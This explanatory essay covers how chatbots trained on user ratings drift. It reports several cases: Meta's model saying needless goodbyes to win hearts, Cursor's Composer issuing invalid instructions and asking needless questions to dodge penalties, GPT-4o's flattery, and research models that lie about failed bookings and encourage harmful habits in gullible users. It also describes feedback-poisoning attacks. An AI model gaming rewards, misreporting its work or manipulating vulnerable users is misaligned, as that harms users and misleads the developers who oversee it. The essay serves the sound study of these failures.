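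Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this conflict in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an automatic tool to search 1.5 million conversations for cases where the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or take over a decision that depended on the user's own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

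The people who rate conversations are self-selected, and the tool mostly measured potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues also accept that some users may really want to hand over a decision. Still, thumbs ratings seem unlikely to teach a model to avoid these cases when users approve of them more than usual. Explicit labels may not solve the problem either, since a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier answer higher on artificial prompts.

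One remedy is to ask for the rating later. For chatbots that advise customers, *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing the evaluator a simulation of what happened after the advice before asking for a rating. Someone who chose a recommended laptop would rate the advice after learning whether the laptop ran the software they needed. This removes the reward for making a bad choice sound good. It works best when the outcome is easy to predict. A simulation of how an angry brother will respond to a text message may be little better than a guess. Asking real users a month later would be more reliable, but fewer would answer, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

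### Chai and longer conversations

An early experiment shows that even two measures of engagement can disagree. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on logs from Chai, an app for talking to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether both would happen. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels, and its weights stayed the same throughout. It normally wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

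The best versions made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test, the researchers gave each reward model its own group of new users and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
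| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back. The margins of error in the last column are about ±4.5 points, so this difference is probably real, though the difference between the second and third rows may not be. A reply can prolong a conversation because it is interesting or because it leaves out what the user asked for. A request for a new reply is a clearer sign than a long conversation that something was wrong.

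The app also asked users for star ratings, 84% of which were the maximum of four. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. One that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than pursuing top ratings, perhaps because many people give four stars out of politeness. None of these measures shows whether the conversations were good for users.

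### Meta and the heart reaction

Irvine's team only chose among replies, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the policy itself on in-product ratings. Meta AI chatbot users can press on a reply to leave a heart, called a Love reaction, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted continued use. New users whose share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot will naturally both praise it and return to it.

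The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict a reply's chance of getting one. They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used the combination to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

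| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many of them.

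The model's farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as other replies to have a heart in the training data. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye several times in a row. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The training may have increased immediate approval while reducing continued use.

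But farewells explain little of the gain. If they still received hearts at twice the average rate, the additional farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Whether this was an improvement depends on what the user needed. A warmer reply to a lonely person may well be better, but the reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so training on hearts did little to prevent factual errors in cheerful replies.

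Despite these side effects, the heart score is useful for comparing models. Across ten earlier versions that Meta had not trained on hearts, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. It also correctly predicted that both trained versions would get more hearts. Helpfulness fell even though the score's predictions were correct, so Han and colleagues recommend using it to decide on a release only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

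Their attempts to correct the reward had mixed results. The reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, a bias that *WildReward* also had to correct. Filtering such examples out of the training data made only a marginal difference, so the team relied on the safety reward instead, but the safety score still fell by a similar amount in both trained versions. Trying several weights was more effective, and the middle version showed no obvious reward hacking, although it used "bye" more often. The researchers also suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high. They did not test this, but it seems better than adding the two scores, because a pointless farewell could no longer make up for an unhelpful reply.

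### Limits on optimisation

Another team at Meta was more cautious with users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated aim was engagement, but their main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. They found users' reactions too noisy even after extensive filtering. They used these reactions only to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would leave a thumbs-up, and the two predictions helped them choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. They consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

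The team released eight versions after the public launch and tested each for a week, and seven raised engagement. The exception, version 12, was over-optimised. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis than before.

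Nie and colleagues responded by keeping each new version's win rate, as judged by the reward model, below 65% and ideally around 60%, because a higher figure suggests that the policy is producing responses the reward model can't score reliably. The next three versions kept to the limit, and engagement rose again. The exact threshold rests on one failure, which is too little evidence for other developers to adopt it. They could more easily adopt the method of comparing two reward models trained on different conversations, which can give a warning before any user sees the new version. Since the reward came mainly from paid annotators, the episode also shows that explicit labels don't prevent over-optimisation.

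### Cursor and edits that users keep

In programming, users' behaviour is better evidence of whether an answer worked. Cursor trains Composer, its own coding model for its code editor, on how users respond to the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, runs its usual tests and releases the result. Because the cycle is short, the training data come from almost the same model as the one being trained, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a behaviour too strongly.

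In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased users by itself. On Chai, adding a one-second delay had shortened conversations by 3%.

A code edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because the programmer has usually had some chance to run the code, though it can still contain a bug that nobody has noticed. The more immediate problem was that Composer found two loopholes in how Cursor turned responses into rewards.

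To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a correctly formatted instruction. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the instruction was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks where it was likely to fail, since this avoided a penalty. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0, a task with a 20% chance of success scores −0.6 on average, so Composer does better by issuing an invalid instruction. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid instructions as failures.

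The other loophole was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, so each attempt works like a bug report. But this only helps if someone notices the attempt. The needless questions presumably annoyed users, but their annoyance didn't correct the model, and the company had to find the problem through its own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues expect better signals as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will then judge finished work instead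 of a single edit. However, these judgements will be fewer and will arrive later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure was an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

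OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, from 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

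The ratings were therefore a cause, but not the only one. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward but otherwise identical, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Meta's experiment shows how adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's own weight stays the same. Adding hearts with a weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%.

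Explicit choices by users may have pushed GPT-4o the same way. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, collected through ChatGPT on a huge scale. Early versions trained heavily on such signals pleased people but showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Side-by-side comparisons give cleaner data than a thumbs-up, but they still record users' immediate judgments.

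OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of the automatic tests required for a launch checked for sycophancy. Results from the automatic tests generally looked good. Users in the live trial liked the model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the training had also rewarded. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, adds that users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH.

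Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and according to Khaleej Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI chose to go by the favourable numbers instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to stop a launch even if users like the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. How it measures satisfaction matters a great deal, because counting return visits would have favoured HH.

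### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to notice because so many people saw it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studies a problem that would be harder to notice, in which a model behaves badly only with users who reward it.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They set up four situations:

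- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** A booking failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to report that it had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme ones.

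These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar ones appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the users so that only 2% still rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. These users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the habit in these users while giving everyone else proper advice. In one example, it gave opposite advice to two users whose profiles differed only in character traits. The effect also appeared when the profiles differed in other ways and didn't describe these users as gullible.

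Good feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because a model that can recognise the 2% can treat them differently without lowering its ratings from everyone else. The 2% could also have more influence than their number suggests, supplying almost a third of the thumbs-up examples if they always gave the highest ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, since the model normally has no information about the person who will grade its answer. Chatbot users, by contrast, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation.

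Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead avoided bad ratings by talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Overall, though, the filter worked poorly because the borderline conversations that passed were enough for the model to learn the harmful behaviour.

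Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. When safety data was added to the training, some models scored better than before while behaving just as badly in therapy conversations. These results are a problem for OpenAI's plan to test for sycophancy before each launch. A typical test might show a model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare its judgments. A model that flatters only dependent users could pass this test. Developers would also need to vary how vulnerable the user appears and examine conversations like those used in training.

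The experiments show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. The booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Current models are also much more capable, which could make them better at recognising that encouragement is harmful or better at identifying whom to encourage. But the central result requires only a few users who reward bad answers and a model that can identify them. Users have praised models for accepting jailbreaks, which suggests that the first condition already holds.

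### Deliberate poisoning

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who, like any other user, can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement or insecure code, and approves those answers. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to other people. General test scores hardly changed, so a company that checked only those would miss the damage.

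The attack depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the data. Adding many more honest ratings gave little protection, probably because honest ratings of unrelated answers don't contradict the false claim. A large user base is therefore less of a defence than it seems. Unlike herding on a forum, the attack works even if nobody else sees the attacker's rating.

The results were weaker in realistic conditions. The model often chose the false statement in a multiple-choice question, but when asked an open question about an invented animal or a news event, it usually kept to its earlier knowledge unless the researchers used far more malicious ratings. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers to the relevant requests. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it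 a new falsehood. They used 7-billion-parameter models without the private safeguards that a large company may have.

Since the number of malicious ratings matters most, a company could limit how many ratings from one account enter the training data, although an attacker can open more accounts. It could also leave out ratings of answers whose wording the user dictated in the prompt, because these are weak evidence of what the model would write for anyone else. Finally, it could check highly rated answers involving facts or code before training on them, which would also catch honest users' mistakes.
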